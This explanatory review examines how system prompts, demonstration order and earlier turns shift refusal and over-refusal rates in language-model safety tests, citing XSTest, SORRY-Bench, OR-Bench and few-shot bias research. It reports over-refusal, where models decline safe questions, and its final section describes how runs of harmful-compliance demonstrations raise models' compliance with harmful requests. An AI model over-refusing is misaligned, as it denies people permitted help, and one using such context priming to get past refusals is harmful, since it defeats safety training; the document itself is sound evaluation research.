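# How demonstration order and priming turns affect refusal rates in language-model safety evaluations

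## What does a refusal rate measure, and how does earlier text enter the test?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. Developers train these models to answer most requests and to decline some, such as those for help with fraud. To find out how well that training worked, developers and outside researchers send a model a fixed set of requests and publish the refusal rate, which is the share it declines. People use it to say that one model is more cautious than another.

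The test request is only the last part of what the model receives. A system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a few example requests with their replies, or a whole earlier conversation may come before it. Models can adapt to this earlier text through in-context learning, which doesn't change their weights, the internal numbers that training sets. In-context learning makes examples useful, but it also complicates testing, because if several refusals in a row precede the request, the reply may depend partly on them.

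### Refusals, answers and the replies in between

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, and compliance is a reply that fulfils it, but many replies do some of both. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sorted replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes replies that decline and then answer anyway. When they gave 250 safe questions to Llama 2, Meta's open chat model, with its original system prompt, it fully refused 38% and partially refused another 21.6%. The refusal rate is therefore 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

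*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) labels each reply as fulfilment or refusal. A reply counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request, even when it opens with an apology, and everything else counts as refusal. The decline-then-answer reply now counts as fulfilment instead of refusal. The refusal label also covers replies that people wouldn't ordinarily call refusals. When Xie and colleagues sent requests in encoded form, most models produced nonsense, which was counted as refusal.

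*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) labels each reply as complied, partial, refused, or clarify (the reply asks a question back). With four labels, the compliance rate no longer equals one minus the refusal rate. Earlier text could therefore lower the compliance rate without adding refusals, by turning full answers into hedged, partial ones.

Current models still give mixed replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model tends to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively and flagged many such replies as failures, including some that discouraged the harmful act.

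Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could have answered safely. Its rate is calculated the same way as the refusal rate on harmful requests, but a high rate is bad because these requests are harmless. Evaluators usually report both rates, since a model that declined everything would score perfectly if tested only on harmful requests.

### From one request to a rate

SORRY-Bench tests a model with 440 requests. A script puts each request in the model's chat format, in most runs with no system prompt or earlier turns. The model replies at temperature 0.7 (temperature sets how random the word choice is, and at zero the output is close to deterministic). A judge, which can be a person, a keyword program or another model, then reads the request and the reply and picks a label. Xie and colleagues used a small Mistral model that they had fine-tuned on human labels. Finally, the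 script reports the share of requests fulfilled. For OpenAI's GPT-4o this was 30%, so its refusal rate was 70%.

Random sampling and mistakes by the judge both add error to a refusal rate. A refusal may also come from something other than the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in the newsletter The Batch in June 2026, describes such a case. Separate classifiers screened every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5 and stopped flagged prompts from reaching it. Evaluators using the API received an outright refusal when this happened. Jordan logs these blocks separately when screening benchmark prompts, which seems right because earlier turns can't change how a model responds to a prompt it never receives.

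Behind the count lies a probability:

P(refuse | request, context, model)

The bar means "given". The expression stands for the chance that this model refuses this request when this context precedes it, with "context" covering the system prompt and all earlier turns. For a model m, a context c and N test requests x₁ to x_N, the refusal rate is the average:

R(m, c) = (1/N) · Σᵢ P(refuse | xᵢ, c, m)

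In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) define their measure in nearly the same way. They average a score over a dataset, and the result depends on the model, the system message and the dialogue history. The usual single-question test is the special case with an empty history.

Most evaluators hold the context c fixed when they measure a refusal rate. Others average over many contexts, often without stating the weights. OpenAI, for instance, builds its "Production Benchmarks" from challenging conversations in real use, so the text before the final message can vary from item to item. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the resulting error rates do not describe average traffic, because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally.

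Even a short context can change the refusal rate substantially. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt and changed nothing else, full refusals of the same 250 safe questions fell from 38% to 14%. Each figure is Llama 2's refusal rate under one value of the context c, not its refusal rate in general.

### What the standard suites send

Four test suites recur in this literature. XSTest contains 250 safe one-sentence questions whose wording resembles unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe questions for contrast. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tests over-refusal on a much larger scale, with 80,000 machine-written safe prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a check. SORRY-Bench tests refusal of unsafe requests, with ten requests in each of 44 topics. *HarmBench* (2024) is a standardized framework for testing whether models keep refusing harmful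 requests under automated red teaming, in which software searches for inputs that make a model misbehave.

According to Jordan, suites of both kinds label single prompts in a cold context, where the test request is the first and only user turn, with or without a system prompt. This kind of test takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it. It also gives every model the same empty history, which helps when comparing them. But people often reach a borderline request in the middle of a conversation, and the cold refusal rate doesn't measure how models respond in that situation.

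An invented example shows the alternatives. Suppose the test request is "How do pickpockets usually distract people on a crowded train?" A traveller might well ask this, and a jumpy model might decline it. An evaluator can send it in three ways:

- cold, with no earlier turn
- after the model has answered a question about what to pack for a day in a big city
- after the model has declined to look up a private person's home address

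Each of these is a context arm, an experimental condition that differs from the others only in the text before the test request. The request is worded identically in every arm, so if refusal rates differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier text caused the difference. In Jordan's experiment, every trial is a fresh conversation with the same system prompt and test request, and only the turn before the request changes.

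### How earlier text gets in

A priming turn is any earlier turn that may influence the reply, whether or not the evaluator intended it to. Such turns enter tests in several ways, usually for sensible reasons.

Few-shot demonstrations are the oldest form of earlier text. A demonstration is an example request and reply that the evaluator puts before the test request to show a pattern. A model without chat training may need a few demonstrations before it gives a reply that a judge can label. Some deployers also add demonstrations to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. A test of the deployed system then has to include those demonstrations. Cui and colleagues list this defence among several, and report that many of the defences they ran on OR-Bench significantly raised over-refusal.

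A scripted turn is an earlier assistant reply that the evaluator or another model wrote. Scripting gives evaluators more control because every tested model receives the same words. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) kept the user's earlier requests but replaced the replies with a short agreeable sentence, random text, or nothing, to test whether the requests or the replies were responsible for the conversation's effect. Scripting is less realistic, though, because it attributes words to the model that it might never have produced.

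An own turn is an earlier reply that the tested model produced itself. Jordan needs own turns to test what a model does after it has really refused something. They are harder to control because the model may answer an opening request that the evaluator expected it to refuse, which leaves the trial without the refusal it was meant to test. Jordan therefore also grades the opening reply, keeps every trial in the main analysis, and runs a separate check on the trials where the model refused. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, the user's messages vary too, because another Claude model plays the user and writes each message as the conversation unfolds.

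Using the model's own turns also costs money, because someone has to generate a conversation for every test request. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this by having each model generate a single set of dialogues, each over 100 rounds long. They cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and reused the pieces as histories for whole datasets, including XSTest.

In tests of agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a file system, the earlier text can come from warm-up tasks. Sun and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks for agents present each threat in an isolated session, whereas a deployed agent typically works through several jobs per session. Their benchmark places 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks before each of 400 harmful ones.

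Finally, an evaluator may run the test items one after another in the same conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) does this on purpose because its prompts are safe only within a scenario, such as a game or an ethics course. Each of the 30 scenarios has 20 prompts, and the model sees the current prompt with up to four of its most recent replies. Each reply is therefore both a test result and context for the next items. DeepSeek-R1's full-compliance rate was 70% over the first five prompts and 56% over all twenty, which implies roughly 51% over the last fifteen. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to deviations that build up through the model's own replies. They may be right, but the prompts run in numbered order and the scenario text appears only at the first turn, so late prompts differ from early ones in more than the preceding replies.

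### Content, mix, order and length

The word "context" covers four properties that an experimenter can easily change by accident. For example, an experimenter might put four exchanges before the pickpocket question discussed above.

Content is what the earlier exchanges are about and how they read. Four questions about train travel differ in content from four about cooking, even if the model answered all eight. The mix is the proportion of refusals to answers. Order is the sequence of the exchanges. Four different exchanges, two refusals and two answers, can be arranged in 24 orders without changing the content or the mix, and those orders produce six patterns of refusal and answer. Length is the amount of text, measured in turns or words.

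Research on few-shot classification has named two of the possible influences. Majority label bias is a pull toward the most frequent answer among the examples, and recency bias is a stronger pull from the examples nearest the end. Adding one more refusal just before the test request changes the proportion of refusals, the prompt's length and the most recent turn all at once, so the experimenter can't tell from the result which change mattered. Replacing an answer with a refusal keeps the number of examples fixed, but it usually shortens the prompt because refusals tend to be short.

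The published designs isolate these properties to differing degrees. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, the history gets longer but the mix stays the same, because the agent carries out ordinary tasks throughout. Jordan varies the content and keeps one refusal in place by comparing a refused request on the same subject as the test request with a refused request on a different subject. Luz de Araujo and colleagues vary length by cutting a dialogue at different points, but each cut also changes which exchange comes last. They generated every dialogue twice with the questions shuffled, which helps, although two orders are few.

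### Why this matters for comparing models

If a given context raised every model's refusal rate by the same number of points, a comparison between models would survive it. The condition is easy to write down. For models A and B, the gap in context c is R(A, c) − R(B, c), and its change from the cold condition is

[R(A, c) − R(A, cold)] − [R(B, c) − R(B, cold)]

Context cancels out of a comparison between two models only when it changes both refusal rates by the same amount. Otherwise, the gap between the rates depends partly on the models and partly on the context used in the test.

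In Anthropic's figures, the ranking of two models reverses when a system prompt comes first. On single harmful requests sent through the programming interface without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 gave a harmless response 96.34% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 94.67% of the time. In the claude.ai app, which adds a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 99.53% compared with 98.54% for Opus 5. Both differences are under two percentage points, but they exceed the margins of error that Anthropic reports. These are not quite refusal rates, because a harmless response can be a safe redirection as well as a refusal.

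The comparison is harder still when the earlier assistant turns are the models' own, because A and B then have different contexts even though the evaluator sent them the same user messages. If A declined the opening request and B answered it, the pickpocket question follows a refusal in A's context and an answer in B's.

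## What did research on few-shot classification find about label bias, recency and order?

Researchers first measured these effects in detail in few-shot classification, where a model sees a few labeled texts and then predicts the label of a new one. For film reviews, the prompt might pair one review with "Negative" and another with "Positive", then end with a third review followed by "Sentiment:". The experimenter compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two words and takes the more likely one as its answer.

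Few-shot classification is much simpler than a safety evaluation. The dataset supplies the right answer, no judge has to interpret a reply, and an experimenter can try four examples in every possible order. Refusing or answering is also close to a two-way choice, so it is reasonable to guess that demonstrations could bias refusal rates in the ways described below. This remains a guess because the early experiments mostly used models that had no chat training and had not been trained to refuse requests.

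### The same reviews in a different order

Most later work starts from an experiment by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) in *Calibrate Before Use*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 175 billion parameters (weights), and did most of the detailed analysis on the smallest. They drew ten sets of four labelled sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, and tried each set in all 24 orders. Changing only the order could move the model's accuracy from 54.3%, where guessing would give about 50%, to 93.4%. Order sometimes mattered more than the choice of reviews.

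In one two-example prompt, Zhao and colleagues put a negative review of a Disney sequel before a positive review of a small independent film, and the model labelled 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. When they reversed the order, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about the level of random guessing.

Adding examples to the prompt didn't reliably help. The spread in accuracy stayed high even with 16, and one example could be worse than none. On DBPedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia-style texts into 14 topics, a single example lowered the small model's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

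Larger models' accuracy varied less on some tasks. With four example film reviews in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.1% with a standard deviation of 10.2 points across example sets, while the 175-billion-parameter model averaged 93.6% with a standard deviation of 3.3. But on CB, where the model decides whether a passage supports a statement, the larger model's standard deviation was 19.4 points.

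### Majority, recency and common words

Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases. The first is majority label bias: when the prompt contained unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, the small GPT-3 leaned heavily towards the more frequent label. This also explains why a single example can lower accuracy, since the model often repeated that example's label.

The model also repeated answers from the prompt when it had to produce a fact instead of choosing a label. In the LAMA tests, the prompt contains four completed facts and one unfinished sentence, for example about where somebody was born. The small GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, though the correct answer was among them 24.7% of the time.

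The model showed recency bias in prompts with equal numbers of each label. When two negative examples followed two positive ones, the model heavily favoured Negative. When one negative example followed three positive ones, the last example outweighed the other three, and nearly 90% of the model's predictions were Negative, although half of the test reviews were positive.

Late examples influenced answers less in fact retrieval. For each example, the table gives the share of answers that repeated its answer, the share that should have, and the difference in percentage points.

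| Position of the example | Model repeated its answer | Correct rate of repetition | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 |
| Second | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 |
| Third | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 |
| Fourth | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 |

The model repeated the third example's answer most often. The fourth example's answer ranks first only after subtracting the cases where repeating it was correct. So the last two examples influenced the model more than the first two, but the final one didn't dominate as it did in P P P N.

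Common token bias, the third kind, is a model's tendency to predict words that were frequent in its training text, and it doesn't depend on the examples. When the prompt contained no examples, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", even though the 14 DBPedia topics were equally common in the test data. Across the topics, the correlation between a label's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

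All three biases usually act as a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, the model gave Positive more than a 50% chance for far too many reviews, but raising the threshold for a Positive answer to 68% would have brought accuracy to 94%. The model could evidently still tell good reviews from bad ones. Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, estimates the shift from the model's answer to an input with no content, such as "N/A". A refusal rate, like the number of Positive answers, measures how often the model gives one kind of answer, so it could change a lot without any change in how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

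### An illustration with log-odds

A little arithmetic shows how one late example can outweigh three earlier ones. If p is the probability of Positive, the log-odds are

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Zero means 50%, values above zero favour Positive, and values below zero favour Negative. This scale is useful because we can add separate influences together.

Suppose a positive example adds 0.2 to the log-odds of Positive in first position, 0.4 in second, 0.8 in third and 3.6 in fourth, and a negative example subtracts the same amount. The order P P P N gives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 − 3.6 = −2.2, so Negative gets about 90%. Moving the negative example to the front keeps the same mix of labels but gives −0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 3.6 = 4.6, so Positive gets 99%.

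This sum is an illustration with freely chosen weights that reproduce the P P P N result, not a fitted model. It describes a single test review that gives no evidence either way, whereas the figure of nearly 90% is a share of predictions over many reviews, each with its own evidence.

The log-odds scale also makes it clearer when context cancels out of a comparison between models. If a context lowers every model's log-odds of refusing by 2.2, a model A that refuses a request 50% of the time will now refuse it 10% of the time, and a model B that refuses it 95% of the time will now refuse it 68% of the time. The gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to 58, although the context had the same effect on both in log-odds. Equal sensitivity to context therefore isn't enough to make a comparison of refusal rates safe.

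### Good orders do not transfer between models

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested whether some demonstration orders work well across models. They ran all 24 orders of four film reviews, two positive and two negative, on several sizes of GPT-3 and on four sizes of its predecessor, GPT-2.

An order that gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. To see whether this was typical, the researchers ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.05 between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, so the smaller model's ranking was of almost no use in predicting which orders would suit the larger one.

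They then compared only the six possible patterns of labels, such as P P N N or P N P N, regardless of which review was in each position. The rankings of these patterns didn't carry over between models either.

Recency bias could be equally strong in two models, and the same prompt could still be one of the best for the first and one of the worst for the second. This is because accuracy depends on the model's initial bias as well as the effect of the late examples. For example, if a prompt lowers the log-odds of Positive by 2.2, a model that leans towards Positive by 2.2 without any examples ends up balanced and may do very well, while a model with no initial lean ends up calling most reviews Negative.

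This explanation is an inference, but another of Lu and colleagues' results fits it. Most of the failing prompts had led the model to give one label far too often. Lu and colleagues could also pick better orders without knowing any correct answers. They had the model write sample texts, predicted labels for those texts under each of 24 orders, and kept the four orders that spread the labels most evenly. Accuracy rose by 13% on average relative to using all orders.

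Accuracy varied less with the larger model here too, though the improvement was uneven across tasks. On the film reviews, the standard deviation was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter one. When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Its figures are less certain because Lu and colleagues tested it on fewer sets and orders to limit the cost.

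### Bias from the text that the model is judging

In the experiments described so far, the bias came from the examples or the label words. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that it can also come from the text being classified. They sorted label biases by whether they came from the label, the context or the text.

- Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label word regardless of context. Common token bias is an example.
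- Context-label bias is what the prompt adds, through the choice and order of its examples and its template. Majority label bias and recency bias both belong here.
- Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the task itself.

Fei and colleagues illustrate domain-label bias with the example of a model that classifies patients as sick or healthy from their medical notes. In ordinary writing, medical terms appear mostly in connection with illness, so the model may favour "sick" whatever the notes report.

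Researchers measured label bias by giving models strings of random words. One test used a dataset of tweets labelled as hateful or neutral, with the two labels almost equally common. The open model GPT-J had no preference between the labels when the words came from general English, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when they came from the tweets. The strings had no grammar or message, so the vocabulary alone must have caused this preference.

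Their measure of domain-label bias is half the summed difference between the two sets of probabilities:

bias = ½ · Σ | P(label | random English words) − P(label | random words from the task) |

If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the tweet task scores ½ · (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45 out of a possible 1. The film reviews showed no such bias, which matters because much of the research on order uses them.

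Demonstrations did little to fix the problem. Fei and colleagues averaged GPT-J's macro-F1, a score that counts every label equally, over three tweet tasks. The average was 56.0 without demonstrations, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. Larger versions of GPT-3 were no better than smaller ones on such tasks.

Over-refusal looks much like this. The safe questions in XSTest share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and a chat model that declines them may be reacting to the words, as GPT-J did with the tweets. Fei and colleagues didn't test refusals, so this is only an analogy.

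### Do the labels have to be right?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that using correct labels in a prompt's demonstrations often made surprisingly little difference. They tested six language models on 26 datasets. They used each model both to predict the label from the text and to score how well the text fits each label, so their results list 12 "models". Each prompt had 16 examples, and in one condition they replaced every label with one drawn at random.

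With random labels, accuracy or macro-F1 dropped by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions. In most cases, random labels were still clearly better than no examples. But when every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. It still did better than with no examples.

Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues took the example texts from an unrelated source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in several of the setups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predict labels directly lost 5 to 16 points. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the kind of text involved, the possible answers, and how the two are laid out.

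This finding is compatible with majority label bias because the two experiments change different things. Min and colleagues drew their random labels with equal probability, which broke the link between texts and labels but kept the proportion of each label about even on average. Majority label bias depends on that proportion. Together, the results suggest that the number of Negative labels in a prompt can matter a great deal even when it matters little whether they are paired with negative reviews. If refusals behave the same way, a demonstration of an unreasonable refusal might push a model towards refusing about as much as a demonstration of a reasonable one.

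Later work suggests the finding is less general. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) examined the probabilities behind the answers as well as the answers themselves, using prompts with few and many examples. Labels in the examples influenced predictions, and models could even learn entirely new labelling tasks from them, but the examples could not fully override associations from training. The models also made more use of labels close to the test text, a recency effect that earlier work had found by a different method.

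### How sensitive are newer models?

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of examples matters as much as the choice of examples in models newer than GPT-3. They used 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the smallest member of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. For each task, they built ten sets of examples, arranged each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test items for each of the resulting 100 prompts.

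Write a(i, j) for the accuracy with example set i in order j. The two measures are:

order sensitivity = average over sets i of [ standard deviation of a(i, 1), …, a(i, 10) ]

selection sensitivity = average over orders j of [ standard deviation of a(1, j), …, a(10, j) ]

Comparing the same order across different sets of examples requires a common starting arrangement. Li and colleagues grouped classification examples by label, sorted them alphabetically, and applied the same ten shuffles to every set. The results are in fractions, so 0.01 is one percentage point.

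| | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 0.0197 | 0.0225 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0234 | 0.0198 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion | 0.0362 | 0.0364 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0119 | 0.0155 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.0157 | 0.0262 |

On average, swapping in entirely different examples changed accuracy only about 14% more than shuffling the same ones. For GPT-5 nano, shuffling had the larger effect. Li and colleagues write that it seems to be the most order-sensitive model of all, which their own numbers don't support. Two distilled DeepSeek models and the 8-billion Llama 3 have higher order sensitivity. What stands out about GPT-5 nano is the ratio of the two measures. (They also describe the GPT-3 result as over-reliance on early examples, when Zhao and colleagues had reported a pull towards late ones.)

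The standard deviation of two points describes a typical distance from the average, whereas the 39 points between GPT-3's worst and best orders are the distance between two extremes. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 24 orders will on average lie about 3.9 standard deviations apart. A standard deviation of two points then corresponds to a range of about eight, and GPT-3's range of 39 points implies a standard deviation of about ten, close to the 10.7 that Lu and colleagues report for the same size of GPT-3 on the same dataset. The drop from roughly ten points to two is still a large improvement, but part of it may come from the tasks, because Li and colleagues average over seven datasets and use between 8 and 28 examples instead of four.

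Averaging also hides some very large order effects. GPT-5 nano's order sensitivity was about 0.01 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 0.061 on DBPedia. In a second experiment with 128 orders, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 32.6% on DBPedia, while its best orders reached 64.3%.

A more serious limitation for refusal rates is that both measures use accuracy. Suppose a test has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. In one order the model mislabels 20 positive reviews as Negative, and in another it mislabels 20 negative reviews as Positive. Accuracy is 90% both times, so order sensitivity is zero, but the share of Positive answers rises from 40% to 60%. A refusal rate is also a share of answers, so it could differ considerably between orders with the same accuracy.

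Some of the measured sensitivity may come from run-to-run variation in a model's answers rather than from order. Each cell of the grid contributes only one accuracy figure, so the formula can't separate the two. Li and colleagues also left out the full-size GPT-5 and Claude because of the cost, and today's strongest models are newer than those.

They did find that testing 128 orders on a separate set of up to 1,000 labelled items could identify one that performed close to the best available. But the chosen order was only good for its own task. On GSM8K, for instance, models averaged 43.9% with the order chosen for that dataset, and 40.0% with either a random order or the order chosen for MATH, another set of mathematics problems. Together with Lu and colleagues' result across models, this makes it unlikely that anyone will find a neutral order that evaluators could adopt as a standard.

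### Why would order matter at all?

When a language model computes its internal representation of a word, it can draw on earlier words but not on later ones, a restriction known as the causal attention mask. The model therefore processes the first example without any information from the others, and the last one with information from all of them. Swapping two examples changes how the model processes both. This explains why order can matter, but not why late examples should have more influence.

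In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) gave open models five examples in all 120 orders. They recorded the embedding at the end of each prompt, the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next word. Prompts with the same first example had similar embeddings, as did prompts with the same last example. The first example usually had the stronger effect.

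That can be consistent with recency bias, because similar embeddings only mean that two prompts are likely to get similar predictions, and don't show which label those predictions favour. The first example could strongly affect how the model processes the rest of the prompt while the last example biases the answer towards its own label.

To find the cause, Pham and colleagues trained small models with and without the causal mask, and with and without positional encoding, which marks each word's place in the sequence. The start of a prompt had extra influence only in models with the mask. The influence of the end depended on a combination of the mask and the kind of positional encoding, and they acknowledge that they can't fully explain it. Their account therefore explains the influence of the first example better than that of the last, but the classification experiments mostly found that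 the last example had more influence.

They also give a mathematical argument for the importance of the beginning of the prompt. Under idealised conditions, two prompts that share their first token (a word or piece of a word) end up with the same embedding if the model has enough layers. But in many few-shot prompts every example begins with the same word, such as "Review", so the argument would predict identical results for every order. Results clearly do vary with order, so the argument can't be a full explanation. It may describe a tendency in the early layers, where the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model put 80% to 90% of its attention on the first token.

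A different kind of explanation treats the examples as evidence about what sort of document the model is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed this idea (they are a different group from the one behind SORRY-Bench). A prompt might read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and then "Marie Curie was". Many continuations are possible, but the first two lines suggest a list of nationalities, so "Polish" becomes likely. In their formula, the model averages over the possible hidden concepts, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt:

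P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Majority label bias can be interpreted this way. A prompt that contains mostly positive reviews could come from a page that collects praise, where the next review is likely to be positive too. Similarly, a conversation in which the assistant has declined three requests might look like one in which the assistant generally declines requests.

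The same idea has trouble with order. If the examples are independent pieces of evidence, the weight of a concept after two of them is

P(concept | e₁, e₂) ∝ P(concept) · P(e₁ | concept) · P(e₂ | concept)

and swapping e₁ and e₂ changes nothing. Order can matter only through the joins between examples, because a model trained on ordinary documents will find some sequences more natural than others. The mathematical proof treats those joins as a small error. Yet when Xie, Liang and colleagues trained a small model on artificial data built to fit their theory, accuracy still differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same four examples. They list sensitivity to order among the phenomena that their experiments reproduce, but the theory itself doesn't predict it.

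*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether early examples still affect a model's predictions after later ones contradict them. Small models learned to continue sequences of number pairs generated by either a linear or a quadratic function. At test time, the sequence began with up to 20 linear examples and then switched to quadratic ones. More linear examples generally made the later quadratic predictions worse. Adding quadratic examples after the switch improved the predictions, but each additional one helped less. The early examples therefore kept some influence, which fits a weighted sum better than a rule that only the last example counts.

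These are tiny models trained on artificial data, and Rød and colleagues caution against reading the numbers as estimates for large language models. In one comparison that is still relevant to ranking models, they trained the same architecture on the same two kinds of function but varied the schedule. Models that saw linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest when the examples in a prompt switched to quadratic. Models that saw the two kinds in random order recovered least, and after a long run of linear examples, extra quadratic ones barely helped them. The training schedule alone changed how strongly a model's answers depended on earlier text in the prompt.

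## Does the order of demonstrations change how often a model refuses?

By 2024, researchers had shown that long runs of harmful demonstrations lower a chat model's refusal rate. Most of that work used only harmful examples, so it remained unclear what a model learns from them and whether their order matters. Dai and Patel (2026) studied both questions in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by mixing two kinds of demonstration in one prompt.

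### Two kinds of compliance

In these experiments, a harmful demonstration pairs a harmful request with a reply that fulfils it, and a harmless demonstration pairs an ordinary request with a helpful reply. The assistant complies in both, so no prompt contains a refusal.

Dai and Patel tested four open models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-4-31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI. They presented the demonstrations as earlier turns of a chat, then sent one of 1,404 harmful test requests from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third collection. They ran each request twice, with a separate random draw of demonstrations each time, for a total of 2,808 replies per condition.

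WildGuard, an open moderation model, labelled each reply as a refusal or not. Every reply not labelled a refusal counted as compliance, the reverse of the rule in SORRY-Bench. So if a long prompt makes a model give muddled replies, those replies raise the compliance rate here.

Write b for the number of harmless demonstrations, h for the number of harmful ones, and P(b, h) for the probability that the model complies with the test request. The experiment compares three hypotheses:

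- **Total count:** P depends only on b + h. The model learns that "the assistant complies", whatever the request.
- **Harmful count:** P depends only on h. The model already answers ordinary requests, so further examples of that tell it nothing new.
- **Joint count:** P depends on b and h separately. Harmless demonstrations can then raise compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

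To test whether the compliance rate depends only on the total number of demonstrations, Dai and Patel fixed the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the harmful share from none to all. For Llama, Gemma and OLMo, the compliance rate generally rose with the harmful share, and a chi-squared test rejected the total-count hypothesis at every total.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS. Its compliance rate stayed low throughout, though the differences were statistically significant at four of the six totals. The differences disappeared when the harmless demonstrations were rewrites of the harmful requests, with similar wording and length. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish the two kinds of demonstration, but for GPT-OSS that conclusion depends on which harmless demonstrations they used.

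For the other three models, the rewrites rule out a simpler explanation. Harmful demonstrations resemble the test requests, and a model might just copy more from examples that look like the question. But the harmful share still mattered when the harmless examples looked similar too, and also when they came from OR-Bench, whose safe prompts sound unsafe. (The one exception was OLMo with only four demonstrations from OR-Bench, where the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.)

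This differs from few-shot classification, where Min and colleagues found that it often made little difference whether an example's label matched its text. In Dai and Patel's prompts, the "label" is always compliance, and the request paired with it matters a great deal.

### What harmless examples add

Dai and Patel next fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of complying as a sum:

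ln( P / (1 − P) ) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(h + 1) + β₂ · ln(b + 1)

The second coefficient, β₂, distinguishes the remaining hypotheses. If it is zero, only the number of harmful demonstrations matters. If it is negative, harmless demonstrations dilute the effect of the harmful ones, and if it is positive, they amplify it.

Going from 0 to 31 harmless demonstrations multiplies b + 1 by 32. Because the formula uses ln(b + 1), this multiplies the odds of complying by 32^β₂, which is listed in the last column of the table.

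| Model | Cold compliance rate | β₂ | Change in odds with 31 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

The dilution in Llama and Gemma is substantial. If Gemma complied with half of the requests after some number of harmful demonstrations, the formula predicts that adding 31 harmless ones would lower its compliance to about a third. The amplification in GPT-OSS is statistically significant (p = 0.011) but would only raise a compliance rate of 10% to about 11%.

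Recency can't explain the dilution. Dai and Patel put the harmless demonstrations at the start of the prompt, so adding more of them left the text just before the test request unchanged. Adding them lowered the proportion of harmful examples and lengthened the prompt, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The regression also assumes that harmless demonstrations have the same effect on the log-odds whether there are 8 harmful ones or 32.

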